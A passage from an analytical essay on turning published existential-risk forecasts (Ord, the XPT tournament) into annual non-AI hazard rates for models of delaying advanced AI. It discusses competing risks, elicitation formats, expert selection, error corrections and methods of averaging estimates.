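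The third way is to add up Ord's entries for causes other than AI, which total 9.0%. Converting each entry to an annual hazard before adding avoids double counting, because the hazards of independent causes add exactly. The result is 0.091% a year, or 8.7% over the century.

| Method | Non-AI risk per century | λ per year |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 6.7% | 0.069% |
| Division | 7.4% | 0.077% |
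| Adding the separate entries | 9.0%, or 8.7% without double counting | 0.091% |

Rounding can explain the gap between the last two results. Any total between 1 in 6.5 and 1 in 5.5 rounds to one in six, and across that range the division method gives 6.0% to 9.1%. If all of Ord's entries, including AI, are treated as independent, they combine to 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which is consistent with his total. The separate entries are the better starting point because a small rounding error in the total becomes a large error in the non-AI risk.

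All three hazards are a little below the 0.1% that analysts often assume. In Binder's model, with AI risk starting at 10% and falling by 10% a year, the best delay is about 27 years with the lowest hazard and about 24 with the highest. Ord's own margin of error matters more than the differences between the three, since λ could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.27% if every entry were too high or too low by a factor of three.

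The probabilities in the XPT are so small that subtraction and division give the same rate for the superforecasters' total without AI, 0.008% a year. Ord's 0.091% is about 11 times that rate. It is also nearly 80 times the sum of the rates for the superforecasters' named causes, which is just over 0.001%.

### Hazards that change within the forecast

A single yearly rate says nothing about when the danger comes. The differences between the XPT medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100, which Hadshar lists, give a separate rate for each interval. For extinction from nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' medians imply:

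- 2023–2030: 0.001% / 8 ≈ 0.00013% a year
- 2031–2050: (0.01% − 0.001%) / 20 = 0.00045% a year
- 2051–2100: (0.074% − 0.01%) / 50 ≈ 0.0013% a year

The rate rises about tenfold. Spreading the 0.074% evenly gives 0.00095% a year, more than seven times the rate for the first eight years.

For larger probabilities, each median must be converted to a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − P), before the subtraction. The next table shows this calculation for four sets of superforecasters' medians.

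| Yearly rate implied by the medians | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | Spread evenly to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.00013% | 0.00045% | 0.0013% | 0.00095% |
| Extinction, natural causes other than pathogens | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% | 0.00006% |
| Extinction, all causes minus AI | 0.0012% | 0.013% | 0.0070% | 0.0080% |
| Global catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% | 0.052% |

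The rate for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes hardly changes, as expected for dangers that have no reason to grow within a century. This suggests that the superforecasters adjusted their answers to the length of each period, and that the rise for nuclear weapons is not just the result of careless arithmetic.

The rise comes from a growing chance that a nuclear catastrophe, if one happened, would end in extinction. The medians imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 500 would do so before 2030, and about one in 35 after 2050. The chance of a nuclear catastrophe stays roughly level until 2050 and then falls. Superforecasters may have expected larger arsenals or more destructive weapons. They may also have written 0.001% for 2030 simply because extinction within eight years seemed barely possible. The nuclear experts' medians imply a smaller rise, from 0.0025% a year before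 2030 to 0.0086% after 2050.

The total hazard from all causes except AI rises about tenfold after 2030 and then falls by almost half. Spreading the probability evenly therefore overstates the hazard before 2030 and understates it for the following twenty years.

For a delay from the start of 2027 until 2040, the even rate gives a 0.012% risk of nuclear extinction, while the interval rates give 0.005%. For all non-AI causes, the even rate gives 0.10% and the interval rates give 0.12%. How the hazard is spread over time therefore matters a good deal for the nuclear estimate but very little for the total.

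These interval rates don't represent any single forecaster's view, because the person with the median answer for 2030 may not be the one with the median answer for 2100. *Cost-effectiveness of short implants (6–8.5 mm) compared to regular length implants* has a similar problem. It derives failure rates for dental implants in the same way, from results at one, three, five and eight years. The results for each date come from partly different sets of trials, so the calculation can give a negative failure rate for some intervals, which the researchers set to zero. None of the XPT interval rates is negative, but the fall after 2050 could similarly result from combining different forecasters' answers.

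### Ord's century and today's rate

Ord's table has only one end date, so it doesn't show how the hazard changes before then. *The discount rate is not zero* reports that Ord thinks the rate must vary over time.

The economist Philip Trammell explained why this matters in a May 2020 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), a draft paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose research Trammell had supervised. A commenter, riceissa, had used Ord's figures to estimate the risk if economic growth stopped immediately. Riceissa removed AI and unforeseen dangers and reduced the figure for engineered pandemics, which lowered Ord's total for human-made risks from about 19% to between 0.3% and 4% a century. Trammell replied that the 19% was the risk for the whole century, not the current rate, and that most of it came from developments Ord expected later.

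Trammell then supposed that the current hazard was 1% a century and guessed that most of this came from existing nuclear weapons, climate instability and similar conditions. In that case, stopping growth might lower the rate only to 0.8%. When riceissa asked about the numbers, Trammell said they only illustrated the word "most". The 1% is therefore an assumption for the sake of argument and not Trammell's estimate.

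A hypothetical rise in the hazard can show how much timing could matter. If the non-AI hazard was 0.01% a year in 2020 and rises in a straight line, so that the total from 2020 to 2120 matches the sum of Ord's non-AI entries, it would reach about 0.17% a year by 2120. A ten-year delay from the start of 2027 would then carry a risk of about 0.3%, a third of the 0.9% that an even spread implies. The same delay near the end of that period would carry about 1.6%.

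The delay itself may also affect how the hazard changes over time. Riceissa mentioned Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys its inventors. If the danger comes from new inventions, slower invention lowers the risk per year but not the risk per invention, so a pause that also slowed biotechnology would lower λ while it lasted. λ would stay about the same if the danger comes from weapons that already exist.

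In the 2019 draft, existential risk rises as dangerous technologies develop, then falls once people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) extend this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They point out that technological stagnation is not safe if any risky technology already exists, and that faster technological growth can reduce total risk by bringing forward protective inventions and the willingness to pay for them. If a delay to AI slowed growth in general, it might therefore prolong the dangerous period.

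Carl Shulman, quoted by another commenter, objected that the draft treats safety as humanity's joint choice. A world that chose this way would have no nuclear arsenals. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear one another, and greater wealth does not remove that fear. If Shulman is right, a modeller cannot assume that the hazard will fall as the world gets richer.

### When AI may arrive first

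Most published forecasts allow for the arrival of advanced AI before 2100, while λ applies only to the years before it arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* predicts that total risk will stop growing soon after superintelligence arrives, because it will either have caused a catastrophe or be able to prevent all others. If forecasters assumed the same, their probability of nuclear war by 2100 covers only the years before AI arrives, and dividing it by 78 understates the annual risk in those years.

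Statisticians call this problem competing risks. A person who dies of a heart attack at 60 cannot die of cancer at 70, so the share of people who die of cancer understates how many would die of it if nobody died of heart attacks.

Suppose AI arrives at a constant rate a and ends the exposure to everything else, for good or ill. The probability that a non-AI catastrophe happens first, and within T years, is

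P = λ/(λ + a) · [1 − exp(−(λ + a)T)]

When λ is much smaller than a, this simplifies to

λ ≈ P / E, where E = [1 − exp(−aT)] / a

E is the expected number of years before 2100 in which humanity is still exposed. With a at 5% a year and T at 78 years, E is 0.98/0.05, or about 19.6 years. A published estimate of 1% by 2100 then implies a hazard of about 0.05% a year, four times the 0.013% from spreading the 1% over all 78 years.

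| Rate at which AI ends the exposure | Expected years of exposure | λ implied by 1% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 78 | 0.013% |
| 1% a year | 54 | 0.019% |
| 2% a year | 39 | 0.026% |
| 5% a year | 20 | 0.052% |
| 10% a year | 10 | 0.10% |

In Binder's example, raising λ from 0.013% to 0.052% shortens the best delay from about 44 years to about 30.

The rate a has to reflect what the forecasters believed when they answered. A modeller who expects superintelligence within five years should not apply that expectation to a forecast by people who thought it was generations away.

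Among superforecasters who completed the XPT's follow-up survey, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. A forecaster who held both views could have put the chance of such AI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%, or about 0.5% a year. At that rate, the correction raises the superforecasters' λ only from 0.008% to about 0.01%. This inference is rough because the two medians may come from different people and the questions defined extinction slightly differently.

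Ord's 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity within the century corresponds to about 0.7% a year. If he assumed in his non-AI estimates that such AI would end the other dangers, their combined 9% implies a λ of about 0.13% instead of 0.09%. The correction is larger for forecasters who expect AI sooner. In 2022, Metaculus gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041, or about 3.6% a year. At that rate, the correction would roughly triple the hazard implied by a forecast to 2100.

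The correction also depends on what AI does after it arrives. If AI removed half of the other dangers, a published 1% would imply a λ of about 0.02% in the 5% case. If AI doubled them, for instance by making pathogens easier to design, λ would be about 0.007%, roughly half the uncorrected rate. A forecaster who expected AI to increase the other dangers has therefore given a figure that is too high for a world without AI.

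### Why data cannot settle the correction

Even perfect records would leave λ uncertain. If we observed 1,000 worlds like this one until 2100, we might see a non-AI catastrophe come first in 10, advanced AI come first and end the exposure in 970, and neither happen in 20. These numbers roughly match an AI arrival rate of 5% a year and a published risk of 1%.

Finding λ requires knowing how many of the 970 would have suffered a non-AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI had never arrived. If the arrival of AI is unrelated to how dangerous a world is, as the formula assumes, the answer is about 29. But AI might arrive early mainly in worlds with arms races, which would also be prone to war. Then perhaps 100 of the 970 would have suffered a catastrophe, and λ would be about 0.15% a year. If AI instead arrived early mainly in peaceful, prosperous worlds, the number might be only 5, and λ would be about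 0.02% a year.

The records would be identical in all three cases, because AI arrived before anyone could see what would have happened without it. Choosing among the cases requires an argument about what causes both AI progress and war. We can observe only one world, and in it neither the arrival of AI nor the war has happened.

Forecasters could avoid part of the problem by answering a more direct question, such as the chance of extinction by 2100 if nobody builds advanced AI before then. Their answers would still be judgements, but a modeller would not have to guess what they had assumed about AI. They would also need to be told why AI is absent, because a world that has agreed to wait may be more cooperative than one in which AI proved too hard to build or a war destroyed the chip factories.

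### A procedure for converting a published figure

1. Check that the figure is for existential catastrophe, and count the years from the date of the forecast to its end date.
2. Remove AI. If the source lists separate causes, convert each non-AI entry to a hazard and add the hazards. If it gives only a total and an AI figure, divide the survival probabilities, or subtract if step 5 will correct for the arrival of AI.
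3. Calculate λ = −ln(1 − P)/T. Below about 10%, P/T is close enough.
4. If the source gives several dates, calculate a rate for each interval and use the ones that cover the planned delay. If it gives only one date, try a rising hazard as well as a constant one.
5. Estimate how soon the forecasters expected AI to end the exposure, and divide P by the expected years of exposure instead of the full period. Report λ with and without this correction.
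6. Multiply λ by the length of the delay to get the added risk, and compare that with the reduction in AI risk.

Subtracting AI risk from the XPT experts' total for extinction by 2100 leaves 3%, or about 0.04% a year. The AI experts who answered the follow-up survey gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI, and 6% if AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, which suggests they saw at most a one-in-three chance of such AI by then. Correcting for that chance raises the annual hazard, λ, to about 0.05%. A delay from the start of 2027 until 2040 would add about 0.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction without the correction and about 0.7 with it.

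## Why the sources differ by orders of magnitude and how to combine them

Ord's estimates imply a non-AI hazard of about 0.09% a year, nearly 80 times the 0.0012% implied by the superforecasters' medians for named causes. Over the full forecast periods, the totals are 9.0% and 0.09%, which differ by a factor of 100. Ord's entries for unforeseen and other human-made dangers, which the XPT did not cover, account for a factor of about 2.5, and engineered pandemics account for a factor of about 11. Everything else, including Ord's longer period and his entries for climate change and other environmental damage, accounts for a factor of less than four. Engineered pandemics are therefore the best case for studying the disagreement, and two groups in the XPT answered identical questions about them.

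### The outcome and the end date

The choice of outcome can change an estimate enormously even when the same people answer. Williams reports medians for three levels of harm from engineered pathogens by 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| More than 10% dies within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
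| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The superforecasters consider extinction one-eightieth as likely as global catastrophe, and the experts consider it one-third as likely, so no single factor converts catastrophe estimates into extinction estimates.

The extinction threshold may also be stricter than forecasters realised. Vasco Grilo, commenting on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* by Morris (2023), guessed that many participants had pictured losing 99% to 99.99% of humanity. Even the larger loss would leave about 800,000 people, 160 times the XPT's threshold. If Grilo is right, the extinction medians are too high, and asking forecasters about intermediate losses would show by how much.

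The end date matters far less. At a constant rate, Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics by 2120 becomes about 2.7% by 2100, which is lower by a factor of 1.25. The difference is larger if the risk grows over the century, but even if the annual risk in the last 20 years were twice the century's average, the estimate for 2100 would be lower by a factor of only about 1.7.

These figures allow a rough breakdown of the 330-fold gap between Ord and the superforecasters. Changing the end date lowers Ord's 3.3% to 2.7%. The experts' 1% is lower by another factor of 2.7, which reflects both the narrower outcome and any real disagreement between Ord and the experts. The remaining factor of 100, about four fifths of the gap measured in powers of ten, is between the experts and the superforecasters, who answered the same survey with the same definition and end date.

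Ord's figure includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that difference can't explain the whole gap between his figure and the superforecasters', even if they thought collapse much more likely than extinction. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at only 0.8%. If every such catastrophe permanently ruined humanity's prospects, their figure would still be only about a quarter of Ord's. Definitions also don't explain why the experts and superforecasters disagreed with each other.

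### Percentages and "1 in X"

The format of the answer can matter more than any of this, at least for people without training in forecasting. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, it asked members of the same sample to give the chance as "1 in X", after showing them ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

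| Median answer, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first median fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by 600,000. The percentage answers had looked normal because they lay between those of the superforecasters and the experts. They also resemble the earlier results in *Public opinion about existential risk*, where 395 Americans gave a median of 1% for extinction within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. Asking for percentages evidently produces similar answers from different samples, but this doesn't prove the answers are accurate.

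One possible explanation is that people give higher estimates when asked for percentages. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that people mostly see percentages for events such as elections, where the chances lie between 5% and 95%. Someone who considers extinction possible but extremely unlikely may then pick a number that is small by that standard, such as 2%. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then suggested perhaps 15%.

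The rare examples may instead have pushed answers down. When Karger's team repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have used that number just to say "very unlikely". In the second case, their number doesn't reflect a belief about how large the risk is, and converting it into an annual hazard would be meaningless.

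The experiment changed the answer format and the examples together, so it can't separate their effects. Another commenter thought the rare examples probably had the larger effect and proposed a test to separate the two. One group would see the rare examples written as percentages, and another would answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five.

Other evidence suggests that the survey median of 1 in 15 million is too low. Ord puts existential risk from asteroids and comets alone at 1 in a million over the century. The typical extinction rate of hominin species, about one in a million a year, would give roughly 1 in 13,000 by 2100. Eight billion people with agriculture and medicine are surely harder to wipe out than a small population of early humans, but for the survey median to be right, they would have to be more than a thousand times harder, and weapons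 and laboratories would have to add no danger. These comparisons are evidence against the low answers, but they don't show that the 5% estimate is right.

As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not run the same test on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be much smaller than the drop of six orders of magnitude and still matter. A tenfold reduction would lower the superforecasters' total non-AI hazard from 0.008% to 0.0008% a year.

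The superforecasters used very small numbers for individual causes, such as 0.0018% for natural pathogens. Their median for extinction from all causes was 1%, as was the biorisk experts' median for engineered pathogens. If answering in percentages inflated any of the XPT estimates, it more likely inflated these two 1% medians than the smaller numbers. That would also help explain why the superforecasters' total is so much larger than the sum of their estimates for named causes.

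Psychologists have long known that people's judgments of small probabilities are unstable. Morris notes that people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then overweight them. The institute has started testing different formats for eliciting small probabilities, using questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from lightning. Karger said early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others.

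### Who becomes an expert

People who believe a pandemic could end humanity are more likely to make a career of preventing one. A survey of existential risk specialists therefore partly reflects who chose to enter the field.

The XPT's recruitment probably strengthened this effect. In reply to a reader's question about the biorisk experts, the institute said it had advertised on the EA Forum and approached organisations that work on existential risk. It warned against treating these experts as representative and expected them to be more worried than, for example, attendees of the Global Health Security Conference. The 14 experts included eight graduate students and one professor. Six worked on health security, and only two listed synthetic biology or bioengineering as their field.

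Only seven of them answered the final survey, so the median was the fourth-highest answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the seven answers were 10%, 5%, 2%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The median would be 1%. If two sceptics who answered 0.001% had taken part instead of the two most worried people, the median would be 0.01%, the same as the superforecasters'. Recruitment alone could therefore produce a 100-fold gap in a group this small.

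Selection could also have brought the experts' and superforecasters' medians closer together. Karger suggested to 80,000 Hours that the most alarmed experts might have been too busy reducing the risks to spend some 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. The participants may therefore disagree less than the wider communities they came from. Nobody can tell from the tournament whether this outweighed the effect of recruiting through organisations concerned with existential risk.

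A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that personality might matter too. Spending months debating the end of the world is more unusual for an academic than for a superforecaster, so the academics who agreed to do it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The commenter proposed recruiting university staff from unrelated fields as a comparison group.

None of this shows that the experts are wrong, since some people become worried because of what they learn. But participants who gave high estimates for one risk, whether AI, nuclear weapons or pathogens, also tended to give high estimates for the others, which knowledge of virology would not explain. Karger thinks the pattern may reflect a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is.

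Later work by the institute suggests such beliefs are hard to change. The institute brought together 22 people whose estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 were around 25% in one group and 0.1% in the other. After 50 to 100 hours of study and discussion, they understood one another's arguments but had barely changed their estimates. Learning the answer to the most useful question that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Over the next 1,000 years, however, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics gave 30%, so much of their disagreement was about timing. If people disagree about pandemics in the same way, they could hold similar views of humanity's long-term prospects and still need very different values of λ for a ten-year delay.

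### Past events and new mechanisms

Forecasters give similar estimates when they can start from a historical record. Extrapolating from past epidemics gives roughly a 22% chance that a natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity in some five-year period before 2100. XPT participants debated how to adjust this figure. Travel spreads disease faster, and an ageing population is more vulnerable. But many of the worst epidemics struck populations with no previous exposure to the disease, as smallpox did in the Americas, and few such populations remain. Vaccines and antibiotics also reduce the risk. The superforecasters' final estimate was 3.63% and the experts' was 8.14%, only 2.2 times as high.

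The experts and superforecasters also broadly agreed about smaller biological incidents before 2050. According to Williams, the median expert expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people, and the median superforecaster expected 0.68. For biological attacks that kill more than 1,000, the medians were 3.4 and 2. For attacks that kill more than 100,000, the experts' median was zero, while the superforecasters' medians for attacks by states and by other groups add up to about 0.19.

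The experts thus expected fewer very large attacks by 2050 than the superforecasters did, but thought extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 100 times as likely. Their 1% has to rest mainly on something without precedent, such as a far deadlier pathogen, or on developments after 2050, because it can't come from scaling up the attacks they forecast.

The record of biotechnology is too short to establish the size of that risk. Arguments about new mechanisms indicate a direction but are compatible with any figure from 0.01% to 3%.

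Some XPT debates got stuck on whether Ord's estimates counted as evidence. Karger described experts who based a forecast on Ord's book, and superforecasters who objected that it was one philosopher's opinion. If some experts took their figures partly from Ord, combining his estimates with theirs as if the two were independent gives his judgement too much weight.

### When a very small probability depends on a calculation

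A calculated probability can be no more certain than the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the overall probability, making it about 1,000 times the reported one.

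A one in 1,000 chance of error is probably optimistic. One statistical model estimated that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

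Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes among the theory, the model and the calculation. An argument is sound only if all three hold up, so

P(A) = P(T)·P(M|T)·P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. With a nuclear war estimate, for instance, the physics of sunlight and smoke may be adequate while the model of a burning city is not. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 90% and the calculation 99%, the whole argument has only an 88% chance of being sound.

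*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme estimate. At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. Even if the chance of a relevant mistake in the argument were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a mistake were also one in a billion, the result would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is negligible but 10²² times Mangano's upper limit.

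Uncertainty about an estimate extremely close to zero should, on balance, raise it, because the estimate has far more room to be too low than too high, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie noted. Some doubt always remains, since any argument could be flawed, but Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces it, because both would have to fail.

For λ, this reasoning matters most to estimates calculated from a chain of small numbers. The objection to Grilo's six in a trillion a year for nuclear war, quoted earlier, is an example. If there is a 1% chance that Grilo's calculation is wrong, and the risk in that case is Ord's 0.001% a year, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million a year, some 17,000 times Grilo's figure. Similarly, Fodor's 0.0002% a century for engineered pandemics would rise to about 0.1% if it had a 10% chance of being wrong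 and the XPT experts' 1% were the alternative.

The adjusted nuclear figure is still only a hundredth of Ord's, however. The correction can show that an estimate is unreasonably low without showing that the risk is high, and its result is directly proportional to P(X|not A), usually the hardest term to estimate. It also doesn't suit every low figure. A superforecaster's overall judgement of 0.01% should already include the chance of having misunderstood the problem, so applying the correction would count the same doubt twice.

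### Averaging hazards

A modeller who doesn't want to choose between Ord's 0.09% a year and the superforecasters' 0.0012% could give each equal weight. There are two common ways to average them:

- Arithmetic mean: (0.09% + 0.0012%)/2 ≈ 0.046%
- Geometric mean: √(0.09% × 0.0012%) ≈ 0.010%

The results differ by a factor of more than four. If the modeller thinks each number has a 50% chance of being the true hazard, probability theory requires the arithmetic mean over a short delay. The chance of surviving T years is the average of the chances under the two hazards:

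S(T) = ½·exp(−λ₁T) + ½·exp(−λ₂T)

When λT is small, exp(−λT) is close to 1 − λT, so

S(T) ≈ 1 − ½(λ₁ + λ₂)·T

The hazard rate in this expression is the arithmetic mean of the two rates. Over ten years, the higher rate gives a 0.9% chance of catastrophe and the lower rate 0.012%, for an average of about 0.45%. The geometric mean would be 0.10%.

Over much longer periods the arithmetic mean becomes too high because, as in the comparison of Stern's and Ng's rates, most of the chance of surviving comes from the case in which the hazard is low. Over 1,000 years, the two rates together are equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.036% a year. The correction hardly matters for a delay of a few decades.

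Ord's estimate, the higher of the two, supplies about 99% of the arithmetic mean with equal weights. Lowering the other estimate from 0.0012% to zero would reduce the mean only from 0.0456% to 0.045%. The weight given to Ord's estimate matters much more. Reducing it from 50% to 10% lowers the arithmetic mean to about 0.010%, the same as the geometric mean with equal weights.

| Value of λ | Per year | Risk over ten years | Best delay in Binder's model (r0 = 10%, k = 10%) |
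|---|---|---|---|
| Ord only | 0.09% | 0.9% | 24 years |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.046% | 0.45% | 31 years |
| Arithmetic mean, 10% weight on Ord | 0.010% | 0.10% | 46 years |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.010% | 0.10% | 46 years |
| Superforecasters' named causes only | 0.0012% | 0.012% | 67 years |

Someone who prefers the geometric mean because the arithmetic mean looks too high may think Ord's estimate deserves less than 50% weight. If so, it is clearer to use a lower weight and state it explicitly.

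### Averaging opinions

The case for the geometric mean is stronger when several people have estimated the same quantity. Estimates of tiny probabilities are usually off by a multiple. If a forecaster is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, these errors tend to cancel in the geometric mean, because it averages the logarithms of the estimates. In an arithmetic mean, the estimate that is ten times too high dominates.

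The geometric mean of odds also has a useful mathematical property. Suppose two forecasters start with odds o₁ and o₂, and both learn something that multiplies the odds by L. Then

√(L·o₁ × L·o₂) = L·√(o₁ × o₂)

Taking the geometric mean of forecasters' odds gives the same final odds whether they combine them before or after seeing the evidence. This isn't true of an arithmetic mean of probabilities with fixed weights. Very small probabilities are almost equal to their odds, so the geometric mean of the probabilities gives nearly the same result as the geometric mean of the odds.

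The geometric mean is extremely sensitive to low answers. Adding a third estimate of one in a billion a year to Ord's and the superforecasters' lowers the arithmetic mean by a third, to 0.030%, but lowers the geometric mean 47-fold, to 0.0002%. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero. Several XPT participants answered zero, so anyone who applies the geometric mean to the tournament has to drop those answers or replace them with an invented small number.

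The median avoids both problems, because moving the highest or lowest answer further out doesn't affect it. In the example with three estimates, the median is 0.0012%. But the median doesn't reflect how large the high estimates are. If 51 people put the risk near zero and 49 put it at 10%, the median is near zero, although a reader who trusted all 100 equally should put the risk at about 5%.

The resolved XPT questions provide some support for using the median, since group medians were much more accurate than individual forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute also found weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. These short-range questions don't show which method works best for probabilities below one in 1,000. A test on rare disasters that haven't happened would tend to favour whichever method gave the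 lowest figures, whether or not they were right.

Even when the geometric mean gives a good central estimate, a delay model needs the expected risk, which also depends on the uncertainty around the centre. Suppose the logarithm of λ follows a bell curve centred on 0.010%, with Ord's estimate one standard deviation above the centre and the superforecasters' one below. The expected hazard is then about 0.11% a year, higher than either estimate. About half of it comes from a 1.7% chance that the hazard exceeds 1% a year, far above Ord's estimate. The expected hazard therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the upper tail, and two estimates are almost no evidence about that shape.

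The averaging method matters much less if the modeller uses the superforecasters' total without AI, 0.008% a year, instead of their sum for named causes. That total, Ord's 0.09% and the XPT experts' 0.04% have an arithmetic mean of about 0.046%, a median of 0.04% and a geometric mean of about 0.03%. The choice of whether to include unnamed dangers affects λ more here than the choice of averaging method.

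Karger is wary of averaging the experts' and superforecasters' estimates, because the truth may not lie between them. He told 80,000 Hours that he recommends running a model separately with each group's figures, as the economist Matt Clancy did in a study of whether faster scientific progress is worth its risks. Clancy's results changed considerably depending on which forecasts he used. In such cases, Karger advises treating the conclusion as uncertain.
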